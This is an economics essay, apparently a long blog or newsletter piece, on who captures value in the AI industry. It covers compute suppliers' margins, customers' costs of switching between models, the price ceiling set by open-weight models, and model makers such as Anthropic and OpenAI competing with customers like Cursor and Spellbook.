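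The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. It overstates Nvidia's share in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic does much of its computing on chips that Google and Amazon designed, so some of Nvidia's $23 would go to them and their partners. The calculation also counts training as a cost of this year's sales, although a new model may bring in revenue next year. But under any reasonable assumptions, the suppliers make more than the model maker, which is the opposite of what happened with phones.

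Even in the smartphone supply chain, TSMC earned a high margin because it was hard to replace. AI has more suppliers that are hard to replace, and they account for a much larger share of the product's total cost.

### What may change when compute is no longer scarce

Some of these profits, most obviously Nvidia's, come from a shortage of computing capacity that companies are spending heavily to end. Secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter after October 2026. That is still very high, and Nvidia does not expect demand to weaken soon. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, and it forecasts revenue growth of about 75 percent in its 2028 fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

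Anthropic's operating loss also depends on the shortage. If its $5.0 billion of short-term compute had cost 11 percent less, Anthropic would have broken even. At half the price, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion, or 11 percent of revenue. It expects to replace this compute with cheaper capacity from long-term contracts.

The compute shortage may be raising Anthropic's prices as well as its costs. A model maker with no spare capacity gains little by undercutting its rivals, because it couldn't serve the customers it won. Once every company has idle processors, each has a reason to cut prices to put them to use. The 85 percent margin on serving customers could then fall even as compute becomes cheaper.

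Long-term contracts also expose Anthropic to a fall in compute prices. If the market price fell by 30 percent, a rival could rent for $70 what Anthropic had agreed to rent for $100. Anthropic might then have to match the rival's token prices while still paying the old rate. Its suppliers would keep some of their current profits for years after the shortage ended, provided Anthropic could still pay.

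Even if the shortage ended, AI would still differ from smartphones in other ways. Model makers would still pay for computing and training, and charge by the token rather than by the value of the answer.

Cheaper compute would not necessarily make model makers more profitable. In the example, suppose the cost of computing falls from $1 to 50 cents per copy. If the model maker can keep charging $2, its profit rises from $40 to $60 and the developer still earns $160. If competition forces the model maker to cut its price to $1.50, its profit rises only to $42.50, while the developer's rises to about $181 and the app becomes 25 cents cheaper. The outcome depends on how easily the developer can switch to another model.

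## How easily AI customers can change models

An iPhone owner who leaves Apple has to buy another phone, move photos and messages to it, and often pay again for apps. Few people carry two phones, so a developer who wants to reach iPhone owners must deal with Apple. A company that buys tokens can switch more easily, because its software can send one request to Claude, the next to Google's Gemini and another to an open-weight model within the same minute, and its users may never notice.

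Several model makers can therefore compete for each request, like the two platforms the app could choose between in the earlier example. The maker of the best model should then earn no more than the extra value it offers the developer over the next best model, unless something makes the developer reluctant to switch.

### What a change of model costs

Sending a request to a different model takes almost no work. Most models accept text and return text in much the same way, and routing services have removed many of the remaining differences. The largest, OpenRouter, offers hundreds of models through one interface and adds a fee of about 5 percent. A developer who uses it can change models by editing the model's name in the program.

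Switching takes more work when a product depends on one model's behavior. The developer has written instructions to suit that model, tested its answers, and built the software around it, often called a harness, which lets it use tools and remember earlier steps. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) describes an outside harness that beat an AI laboratory's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding test. Within two months, the laboratory had fitted its harness to its latest model and overtaken the best outside alternative. If the fit between model and harness matters this much, a developer who swaps models without further work may end up with a worse product.

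An organisation's stored context and habits can be even harder to move. Staff have learned which tasks they can trust a model with, lawyers and security teams have approved it, and an assistant may hold months of notes about the company's work. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) advises developers to store such notes in a portable form and keep a second model ready. These precautions can protect customers from losing access as well as from high prices. In June 2026, a US export-control order made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for about 20 days, and customers who had tested no alternative had to find one quickly or wait.

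Even a moderate rebuilding cost can let a supplier charge much more than a rival with an equally good model. In the earlier example, a developer who pays $2 for tokens per copy earns $160. Suppose that is a year's profit, and a rival offers an equally good model for $1 per copy. Switching would raise the developer's profit to $202.50, a gain of $42.50 a year. If rebuilding the app costs more than $42.50 and the new model will be out of date in a year, the developer stays, and its supplier can keep charging twice the rival's price. If the new model would last two years, the developer would stay only if rebuilding cost more than $85.

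Frequent releases therefore discourage switching in one way, because they give developers less time to recover the cost of switching. But they also force developers to retest their products even if they stay with the same supplier, and a developer who has to do that work anyway may as well test a rival at the same time.

### How much customers switch

The best evidence on multi-homing among companies comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses records of business customers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of firms that used only one model in a given month fell from over 75 percent to slightly more than 50 percent. But most firms that used at least two models in June 2025 still put over 90 percent of their use on one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were mostly experimenting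 with other models rather than relying on several.

The Azure figures count models rather than suppliers. OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm that used two of them counts as multi-homing even though it depended on one supplier. The figures also leave out models used outside Azure, so a firm that used Claude through Amazon and one OpenAI model through Azure would count as using a single model.

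App developers on OpenRouter seem to mix models more. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that they commonly used several models. But people who choose a routing service probably want to do that, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a bank or an insurer does.

Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest market share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models in December, which accounted for around 60 percent of use, had existed in February. Some of this turnover was between models from the same supplier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were little affected. Demirer and colleagues compared daily use in the 20 days before and after the release, so they would have missed customers who took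 months to change. Market shares can also shift without anyone switching, if new customers choose different models from existing ones.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, estimates how customers respond to prices. Lisk collected 27 weeks of data, to February 2026, on 53 models and combined the models into 20 products, such as one company's cheaper models. Lisk estimates that if one product's price rises by 10 percent, use of a typical product in the same group (open or closed models) rises by about 1.3 percent, while use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1 percent. Customers thus appear to substitute about 15 times more strongly within each group than between the two groups.

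The exact numbers are uncertain. Individual models rarely change price, so much of the variation in Lisk's data comes from customers moving between a company's cheaper and more expensive models. He also estimates that a 10 percent price increase would reduce a product's sales by only about 8 percent. If so, nearly every seller could raise its revenue by charging more. Either the sellers were holding prices down to win customers, or the estimate understates how many customers would leave.

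### Falling prices and the ceiling set by open-weight models

Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model matching GPT-4's test scores fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Yet the average price customers paid in 2025 hardly changed, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, because customers kept switching to better models. Closed models seldom became cheaper after release. Weighted by use, their prices changed in 0.9 percent of weekly observations, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models. The makers of closed models competed mainly by offering a better model at the old price.

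Open-weight models become cheap because anyone with suitable processors can sell access to them. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that in late 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87 to 90 percent less than closed ones with the same test scores.

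A cheap substitute limits what a provider can charge for a closed model, but the limit is much higher for work in which mistakes are expensive than for easy work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, compare MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. A job that needs 100,000 output tokens costs about 12 cents with MiniMax and $2.50 with Opus. If an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, Opus is the better buy once it saves about two and a half minutes of checking. On a simple translation, it may save no time.

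Customers' choices fit this reasoning. In late 2025, OpenRouter users chose much more capable models for programming than for translation, and paid only 17 cents per million input tokens for translation. Most use did not require the best available model. About 90 percent of tokens came from models that Demirer and colleagues rated 0.6 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1, although the best scored above 0.7.

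By August 2026, open-weight models were close behind the leading models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested models with benchmarks suited to each period of AI development. An open-weight model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely known "reasoning" model, released in 2024. In the current period, when models work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

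The delay fell from 8.5 months in the reasoning period to 4.8 months in the agent period, but the gap may not have narrowed, because the leaders were also releasing models faster. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent period, compared with 120 days between leading releases in the reasoning period. Measured in releases, the delay grew from about two to almost three. This comparison is rough, because each release in the agent period may have been a smaller improvement.

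Test scores also miss some of what customers pay for. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined measure, but still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this preference to Anthropic's better products and add that developers can train models specifically for public tests. On one demanding agent test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the best open-weight model scored 67.9 percent, compared with 83.4 percent for GPT-5.5, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*.

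### A third of the work for 4 percent of the money

In July 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, said that open models accounted for roughly a third of AI use but only 4 percent of the revenue. Krikorian, its chief technology officer, called this gap "the prize" in the contest over AI's value.

The two figures come from different periods. According to Shrivastava's account of Mozilla's report, the one-third figure is from late 2025 and the 4 percent is from May to September 2025, when open models had only about a fifth of use. The 4 percent appears to come from Nagle and Yue, who calculated revenue from prices and token counts on OpenRouter. They found that open models had 20.7 percent of tokens and 4.2 percent of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* uses the two figures from this same period, 20 percent and 4 percent.

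A low revenue share is what one would expect from a low price. If open models supply a share s of tokens at v times the average price of closed ones, their share of revenue is

sv / (sv + 1 − s).

Nagle and Yue put v, the price of open models relative to closed ones, at about 0.157, so if open models handle a fifth of the tokens, they should bring in about 4 percent of the revenue. At the same relative price, a third of the tokens would bring in about 7 percent. Customers keep the savings from the lower price. Most of the revenue from open models goes to the companies that run them, so it doesn't measure what their developers earn.

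The figures also cover only OpenRouter, which carried just under 1 percent of the market for API access in 2025, by Nagle and Yue's estimate. Its customers had chosen a service that makes switching easy. If anything, the figures probably overstate the use of open models, although they leave out companies that run them on their own computers.

Even so, closed models received about 96 percent of the spending on a service where a customer could change models by editing one line. The effort of redirecting requests cannot explain this. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers across the market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025, around 70 percent of spending, if they had switched whenever an open model was cheaper and had better test scores than the closed model they used. They suggest that customers may have stayed because of switching costs, trust in familiar brands or lack of information,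 but cannot tell how much each mattered. Some customers may also have had good reasons to stay that the tests did not measure, so the true saving could be much smaller.

A survey for Mozilla suggests that part of the difficulty is getting open models into production. The research firm SlashData surveyed developers in May 2026. Reported sample sizes range from over 950 to 1,494, perhaps because not everyone answered every question. Of the developers using open models, 51 percent had put them into production, compared with 63 percent for closed models. The rates for open and closed models were almost equal at companies with up to 50 employees (53 and 54 percent), but further apart at companies with more than 1,000 (57 and 73 percent). Large companies can pay a vendor to install and support a closed model, and seem to find less help of this kind for open ones. The developers reported these figures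 themselves, and Mozilla has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

OpenRouter's customers moved rapidly towards open models in 2026. By June, its five busiest models by tokens were all open-weight, although closed models still received more requests. A later snapshot in Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* put the open share at 69.1 percent of tokens. That would be about 26 percent of revenue if the ratio of open to closed model prices were the same as in 2025. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that cheaper tokens had cut OpenRouter's own revenue per token by about 60 percent since March.

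The change extended beyond OpenRouter. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But spending on closed models was also growing, since Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters. Cheap models may be taking over routine work and making new uses affordable while customers spend more on closed models for harder tasks.

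### The argument that profit flows past the labs

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argued in May 2026 that the labs training the best models are badly placed to keep the profit. Their customers can leave at any time. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but API customers have no such tie, and those who adapt a model keep the data they used to do so. The labs also depend on a small number of suppliers. Nvidia and the large cloud companies have multi-year contracts for chips and memory that a newcomer could not get quickly.

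Garicano and Saa-Requejo add that most organisations are not held back by a lack of intelligence. A tax authority can already use AI to find suspicious returns, but it must justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model helps little with that. They cite the digitising of American hospital records, on which the government spent $27 billion from 2009. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day completing the records. They therefore expect profit to go to chip suppliers and to organisations that reorganise their work around AI.

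Labs need not lose money for the argument to hold. A lab may earn a good margin on each answer, but it has to spend the money on its next model or fall behind. Anthropic's return to an operating loss in the third quarter fits this pattern, though a shortage of computing capacity was the main cause. The argument is weaker on customers. If they could switch as freely as Garicano and Saa-Requejo suggest, it is hard to see why firms on Azure concentrated their use so heavily, or why spending on OpenRouter stayed with closed models through 2025. Organisations that use AI well may not keep the profit either. If their competitors learn to do the same, much of the gain will go to these organisations' own customers through lower prices.

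One reader, who had co-written a proposal the essay cites, objected that Chinese open models were falling further behind. He pointed to a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and argued that developers' own test results made their models look better than they were. Cloutier and colleagues, who ran most of their tests themselves, found that models were catching up faster. Both claims can be true if the leading models are improving more quickly. A customer who needs the best model today gains little from one that will match it in five months.

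Learning from use could also give a lab a lasting lead. Google's search engine improved as more people used it, which brought in more users and helped it beat Microsoft. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that this will happen generally in AI, because corporate contracts usually bar labs from training on customers' data and because the leading labs' advantage in scale is smaller than Google's was. They accept that it may happen in coding, because a lab that runs its own coding assistant can see which suggestions work, and programs are easy to test.

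They describe a model that improves itself as the extreme case of such learning. If the best model speeds up the work on its successor, a small lead can grow. Easy switching then protects customers less, because it depends on having an alternative that is nearly as good. In the earlier example, a service was worth $10 on the better platform and $7 on the weaker one, so the better platform could take no more than $3. If the service's value on the weaker platform falls to $2, the better platform can take up to $8, even though the customer can still leave.

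### When experience ties a customer to a model

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine the opposite situation, in which rival models are about equally capable but a customer has learned to work with one of them. In the first period of their theory, a company builds a product on an established developer's model. In the second, it can stay or move to a newcomer's model.

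The company chooses how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. More effort makes the product better and increases its use by the same amount. Each unit of use brings in revenue θ and costs a fee w. In the first period, adaptation costs

cQ² / (1 + η),

where c sets the general level of cost and η is the model's openness, meaning how much documentation, software and other material its developer releases. Openness makes adaptation cheaper, and the company's most profitable effort is

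Q₁ = (1 + η)(θ − w) / (2c).

In the second period, the company's experience divides the cost of adapting the old model by 1 + kQ₁, where k measures how much it learns from use. But material released by the established developer also helps with the newcomer's model, and divides that cost by 1 + η. The two developers otherwise offer the same terms, so the company stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η.

The established developer can thus keep its customer by releasing less of its model, or by charging a lower fee early on so that the customer uses the model more and gains experience. The table applies the theory to the values in one of Xu and colleagues' charts, where the fee can be 0.5 or 2.5 and full openness is 1.5.

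| Learning from use, k | Developer's strategy | First fee | Openness | First-period use | Customer's later choice | Developer's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Leaves | 7.8 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.7 | Stays | 8.1 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Stays | 9.5 |

When experience matters little, the developer releases everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. When experience matters more, it keeps the high fee but withholds material that would help a rival. When experience matters most, it charges little and releases a great deal, because heavy early use is enough to keep the customer. A low price and generous access may therefore be signs that the developer expects lock-in.

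In this last case, a rule requiring full openness reduces the total benefit to all the companies and users by about 3 percent. The developer knows it will lose the customer, so it raises its first fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. With these values, however, the trap appears only when k is above about 0.257, close to the highest value the theory allows. When k is 0.25, the same rule raises the total benefit by about 6 percent.

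The theory assumes that the customer considers only its current profit when deciding how much to adapt a model. A more careful company would anticipate its later dependence and keep its tests and notes usable with other models. Xu and colleagues find that when some experience carries over to a rival, the developer has more trouble keeping the customer and the trap can disappear. They propose measuring how much carries over by giving teams with different amounts of experience new tasks on both the familiar model and a rival. If experienced teams need less work on both, their knowledge is portable.

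A model maker that sells only API access lacks Apple's hold on end users. It has to retain developers directly, and may have to give up income early on to do so.

The supply of open-weight models also depends on their developers' strategies. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate from data on Hugging Face that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer. They conclude that companies release models mainly because outside use helps them improve later ones and attract more customers. A company that no longer expects this return may stop releasing them. Meta, which had released its Llama models openly, introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without publishing its weights. Models already public will continue to limit the price of work they can do well, but a much better closed model will face no such limit unless someone releases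 an open rival.

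## When model makers compete with their own customers

A company that can change models easily can still lose its customers to the firm that makes the model. Anthropic sells tokens to companies that make coding tools, legal software and programs for financial analysts, and it sells its own products in all three fields. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) described Anthropic's industry-specific tools as a threat to companies that build on its models. In October, Anthropic said it may compete with application startups "from time to time" in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026).

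The last premise of the argument from smartphones is that platform owners can take over the downstream markets they want. Apple and Google took little of the total profit this way, mostly because they entered small markets, but Leyden found that fewer new apps appeared in markets Apple entered. Model makers could take more, because each additional product may cost them much less than it cost Apple and Google.

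### What it costs to enter a market

Apple had to write each rival app separately, and its work on Measure did not help it build Translate. But a model maker that improves how its model reads long documents gets a better tool for lawyers, accountants and insurers at once. To sell to each group, it may then mostly need to write instructions, connect other software and hire a sales team. Spellbook, a Canadian company whose software drafts and reviews contracts, describes Anthropic's Claude for Legal as a bundle of ready-made legal documents, plugins for tasks such as contract review, and connectors to systems that law firms already use.

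The earlier app example shows why the cost of entry matters. If the store's owner replaced the app completely, it would receive all $250 of sales instead of a $75 commission. If the model maker sold its own app, it would pay only $1 per copy for computing, charge $5.50 and earn $202.50, instead of the $40 it earns from selling tokens.

| | App store owner | Model maker |
|---|---|---|
| Profit while the outside app sells | $75 | $40 |
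| Profit from replacing it, before development costs | $250 | $202.50 |
| Most it would spend on developing its own version | $175 | $162.50 |

The smartphone platform owner and the model maker have almost the same amount to gain from building a rival app. If the app costs $200 to develop, neither should build it. If the model already does most of what the app needs to do, and finishing it costs only another $50, the model maker nets $112.50. Real gains are smaller, because a new product seldom wins every customer.

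### What the downstream firm still owns

Harvey, a legal AI company, once had its own model tuned for law. According to Sacra's *Legal AI Moat Shifts to Workflow*, it had dropped that model by June 2025 because general models had caught up, and it began combining several of them. Harvey's legal tuning had made up for what general models lacked, so it lost its value as those models improved.

Other assets become more useful when models improve. Thomson Reuters owns legal databases that no model maker can recreate by training a better model, and a better model can make more use of them. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's terms, such a company's investment earns more as the underlying technology improves. Suppose a law firm would pay $10 for a specialist program and $8 for the model maker's own, so the specialist adds $2 of value. If a new model makes both products worth $1 more to the firm, the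 specialist still adds $2. If the new model adds $1 only to the model maker's product, because the specialist had already solved the same problem itself, the specialist adds just $1.

Private data is the clearest asset of this kind, but many startups have little of it. The contracts they process belong to their customers, who can take them elsewhere.

Integration can also protect a company. Spellbook works inside Microsoft Word, flags missing definitions and bad cross-references, and applies each client's own rules to incoming contracts. Sacra considers these features harder to copy than drafting. Anthropic's first legal plugin, in February 2026, lacked Word integration and connectors to law firms' systems, but its later product had both. A lead in integration may last only months if the model maker decides the market is worth the effort.

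Legal responsibility gives software companies only limited protection against competing model makers. A lawyer who files a document with invented cases must answer to the court, whichever program produced it. A software company gains an advantage only if it accepts some of that risk, such as by promising to compensate clients for errors, and a large model maker could afford to make the same promise. The model maker would find it harder to quickly match a long record of reliable work for cautious clients.

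### Cursor, Claude Code and Codex

Software development was the first large market in which the labs competed with their customers. Anthropic opened its coding agent, Claude Code, to testers in February 2025 and to everyone in May, the same month OpenAI previewed its own agent, Codex. Cursor relied heavily on both companies' models, so its main suppliers were now also its rivals.

Cursor's annualised revenue doubled to $1 billion between June and November 2025, but Claude Code grew faster. By June 2026, PitchBook put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of coding work by businesses at 54 percent. As with Google Photos, the owner's entry coincided with rising demand for competing products.

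Anthropic also had a cost advantage. In the example, a developer who pays $2 for tokens loses money on any sale below $2, while the model maker profits at any price above $1. The model maker has a reason not to undercut its customer by charging less than $2, because it already earns $1 on each copy the customer sells. It can still favour its own product in other ways. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had stopped outside coding programs such as OpenCode from running on customers' flat-rate Claude subscriptions. Users of those programs had to pay the metered price, which could be far higher for heavy use.

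Cursor responded by training its own models. It released Composer 2 in March 2026, and TechCrunch reported that the company had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing used for the final model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could withdraw Composer 2, and Cursor could adapt it using what it had learned from its own users. Few application companies have enough users or money to do the same.

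In April 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's model company xAI, announced an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and by late August had completed the purchase. According to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026), Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI division. This outcome fits both readings of the smartphone comparison. Cursor's founders and investors captured a great deal of value while depending on other companies' models, but Cursor, the most successful independent coding company, became part of a model maker.

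### When a lab cuts off a customer

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. It doubted that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke them. Cursor could keep the models it had until the shutoff but would not get new ones.

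In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Windsurf said that Anthropic had withdrawn most of its direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, a different company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored its access. That August, Wired reported that Anthropic had also cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude, except for safety tests and comparisons between models.

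Wired quoted the contract term Anthropic relied on, which forbade customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service", including by training competing models. OpenAI's and Google's terms were narrower and aimed mainly at competing models. Read literally, Anthropic's wording covers more companies each time Anthropic launches a product. For example, a contract-drafting program built on Claude did not compete with Anthropic in 2024 but does now.

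Anthropic has used this power much less than the wording allows. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) argues that Anthropic had broader grounds than OpenAI for dropping Cursor, yet it was giving Cursor more capacity. Anthropic had also been buying computing power from SpaceX for five months, so it could have lost a supplier as well as a customer in a dispute.

In all three documented cases, the customer was a rival lab or had one as its new or prospective owner. None involved a lab cutting off an independent company because its product sold too well. Losing access to one model also does less harm than losing access to the App Store. When Apple removed *Fortnite*, Epic could no longer reach new iPhone customers, whereas Cursor could still reach all its users and offer them other models. The risk is greater for a product that works well with only one model. A lab can also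 hurt a customer just by giving it new models later than everyone else.

### Spellbook changes supplier

Spellbook is a much smaller company. According to a profile titled *Spellbook*, it has more than 4,000 law firms and in-house legal teams as customers and was on course for $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 2026. It had relied on Claude for years. In a customer story Anthropic published, Spellbook engineer Jordan Weir said he had assigned many features to Anthropic's models because they had often been substantially ahead.

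On 2 February 2026, Anthropic released a legal plugin for Claude. Shares in legal publishers fell the same day. Pajkovic (2026) reports in *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI (2026 Guide)* that RELX, which owns the LexisNexis legal database, had its steepest one-day fall since 1988. In November, Forbes reported that Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

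Spellbook was well prepared to switch because it already had tests that let it judge a new supplier quickly. Its team used Anthropic's Fable model to draft criteria for a good answer, had lawyers check them, and then looked for the models that came closest to meeting them. One test repeated the same contract review ten times to see whether a model flagged the same problems each time.

But switching did not remove Claude for Legal from the market, and Spellbook spent too little for its departure to change Anthropic's plans. If Spellbook spent a third of $100 million on tokens, that would be about $33 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $67 billion a year in the third quarter, about 2,000 times as much.

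Leaving may even have given Anthropic more reason to compete. In the example, the model maker earns $1 on each copy that its customer sells. If it wins the same buyer with its own product at $5.50, it earns $4.50, which is $3.50 more. Once the customer buys tokens elsewhere, the model maker earns nothing from the customer's sales, so winning the buyer adds $4.50. Income from tokens had restrained Anthropic much as a commission restrains a phone platform's owner.

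OpenAI had also entered the legal market by then. *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026), published on 17 September, announces a version of GPT-6 Astra with settings and tools for legal work. OpenAI offers it both to law firms and to companies such as Harvey and Legora that want to build on it. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that 26 legal software companies had plugins for ChatGPT at the launch. OpenAI thus gave other companies a larger place in its plans, but it still sold to the law firms that Spellbook wanted as customers.

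Spellbook may have had other good reasons to move. It stopped financing a direct competitor, gained experience with a second supplier, and may have got a lower price, since OpenAI was offering discounts to Anthropic's customers at the time. None of this protected it from a lab that wanted its market. Its better defence may be a newer product that prepares and renews contracts. Spellbook launched it in June, and its chief executive called it "bigger" than the company's first product, according to McLauchlan (2026) in *Spellbook aims to write and renew the world's contracts with AI*.

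So far there is little sign that the labs' entry has reduced their customers' sales. Sacra's *Foundation Models Expand Legal Funnel* reports that publicity about Claude increased requests for demonstrations of Spellbook. The Information reported rising revenue at Rogo and Hebbia, which sell AI to financial firms, despite the threat from Anthropic's finance product. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) puts the combined valuations of legal AI companies at $20 billion, although it expects the labs to collect the profits. Those valuations depend on investors' expectations, which could change as suddenly as they did for legal publishers in February.

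### Why labs may have to sell products

In *Up the Stack* (July 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the policy researcher Akash Kapur argue that the labs have little choice but to compete with their customers. They expect selling access to models to become a poor business, and they think the labs can earn lasting profits only from products that customers find hard to leave.

One historical argument about AI is that companies that build expensive infrastructure rarely keep much of the value it creates. It draws on railways, electricity, telecoms, aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices collapsed and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep only 2 to 4 percent of revenue as net profit. But cloud computing and leading-edge chip manufacturing,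 the two industries closest to AI, were exceptions. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's, attributes the low profits of railways, electricity and telecoms mainly to regulation. The history therefore gives only modest support for predicting the same outcome in AI.

The economic premise is stronger. When two firms sell identical products and each can supply the whole market, either can win every customer by charging slightly less, so the price falls to marginal cost. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two firms are enough to eliminate the profit. Narayanan and Kapur argue that models come unusually close to these conditions. At least three labs have models of similar quality and cost, distance does not matter, prices can change at any time, and customers can switch easily.

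In the example, two such model makers with computing costs of $1 per copy would end up charging $1. They can charge more if there is a shortage of computing. At a price of w dollars per copy, the developer buys tokens for 50 − 5w copies, so if each model maker can supply only 15 copies, they sell all 30 at $4. Neither gains by charging less, because it has nothing more to sell, and neither gains by charging more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expects scarce computing to keep the labs' margins high. Narayanan and Kapur consider the shortage temporary. They are probably right in the long run, but companies that have to survive the next few years need to know how long the shortage will last.

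Prices in 2026 gave some support to both positions. Parekh describes how OpenAI used deep discounts to draw Replit, Rippling and others away from Anthropic. Landymore (2026), in *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore*, reports that spending on Anthropic's flagship model levelled off as customers found cheaper models good enough. In October Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can limit everyone else's prices without winning much of the market. Yet The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* found that Anthropic was strict about discounts once customers had used up the tokens they bought, which a company selling an identical product could not afford to be.

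Narayanan and Kapur also calculate that selling model access could not pay for the $4 trillion to $8 trillion that companies may invest in AI infrastructure. At a net margin of 5 percent, recovering that sum in five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue. This calculation overstates the difficulty because it counts the cost of equipment twice. Companies normally subtract that cost, spread over the equipment's life, when they calculate net profit. If the equipment lasts five years, any net profit over that period is what remains after revenue has covered its full cost.

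### Whether products keep their customers

Narayanan and Kapur next argue that products give customers more reasons to stay than models do. After a year of use, an assistant holds a company's documents, past conversations and working methods. Staff learn how to use it and may forget how to do the work without it. Contracts can commit the company for several years. Where quality is hard to judge, as with legal advice, customers may stay with a supplier they trust even if nothing else stops them from switching.

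Customers would find it hardest to leave what Narayanan and Kapur call a digital worker, an agent that takes part in the work of many teams. They give Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first example. Such an agent would learn things about the organisation that nobody had written down, and a company that replaced it would lose that knowledge. Its maker could also compete for the money that companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software.

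A lab that sells a finished product can also see more of what the customer gains. It could charge for each customer complaint it resolves, or take a percentage of the costs it saves, which would restore something like Apple's commission. Narayanan and Kapur doubt this will happen soon, because both sides can manipulate the measure. A customer could put three problems into one complaint, and the lab could close complaints without solving them.

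There is still little evidence that these products keep customers for long. PitchBook argued in June that Claude Code's advantage would outlast its lead on benchmarks because companies had built the tool into the systems that test and release their software. By October, according to Parekh, Rippling had moved its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported that Anthropic's share of spending by first-time business buyers had risen from about 40 percent in early December 2025 to over 73 percent in March. Those buyers had no earlier supplier to leave, so the figures show only that OpenAI's head start did not win it new customers.

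Customers who expect to become dependent on a supplier can also demand a discount up front. Suppose an assistant costs $30 per employee a month, and moving to an equally good rival would cost $240 per employee in lost notes and retraining. Over two years, the supplier could charge $10 more per employee each month than the rival without losing the customer. But if several labs compete for the customer at the start, each can offer up to $240 per employee in discounts. These discounts may use up most of the profit that the labs expect to make later.

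### Software companies that were there first

Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that the labs must compete with companies that already have these advantages. Salesforce, Workday and SAP hold much of the data that would make an assistant hard to replace. Microsoft can include its Copilot assistant in Office subscriptions, and Google can include Gemini in its own office programs, so the AI seems to cost the customer nothing extra.

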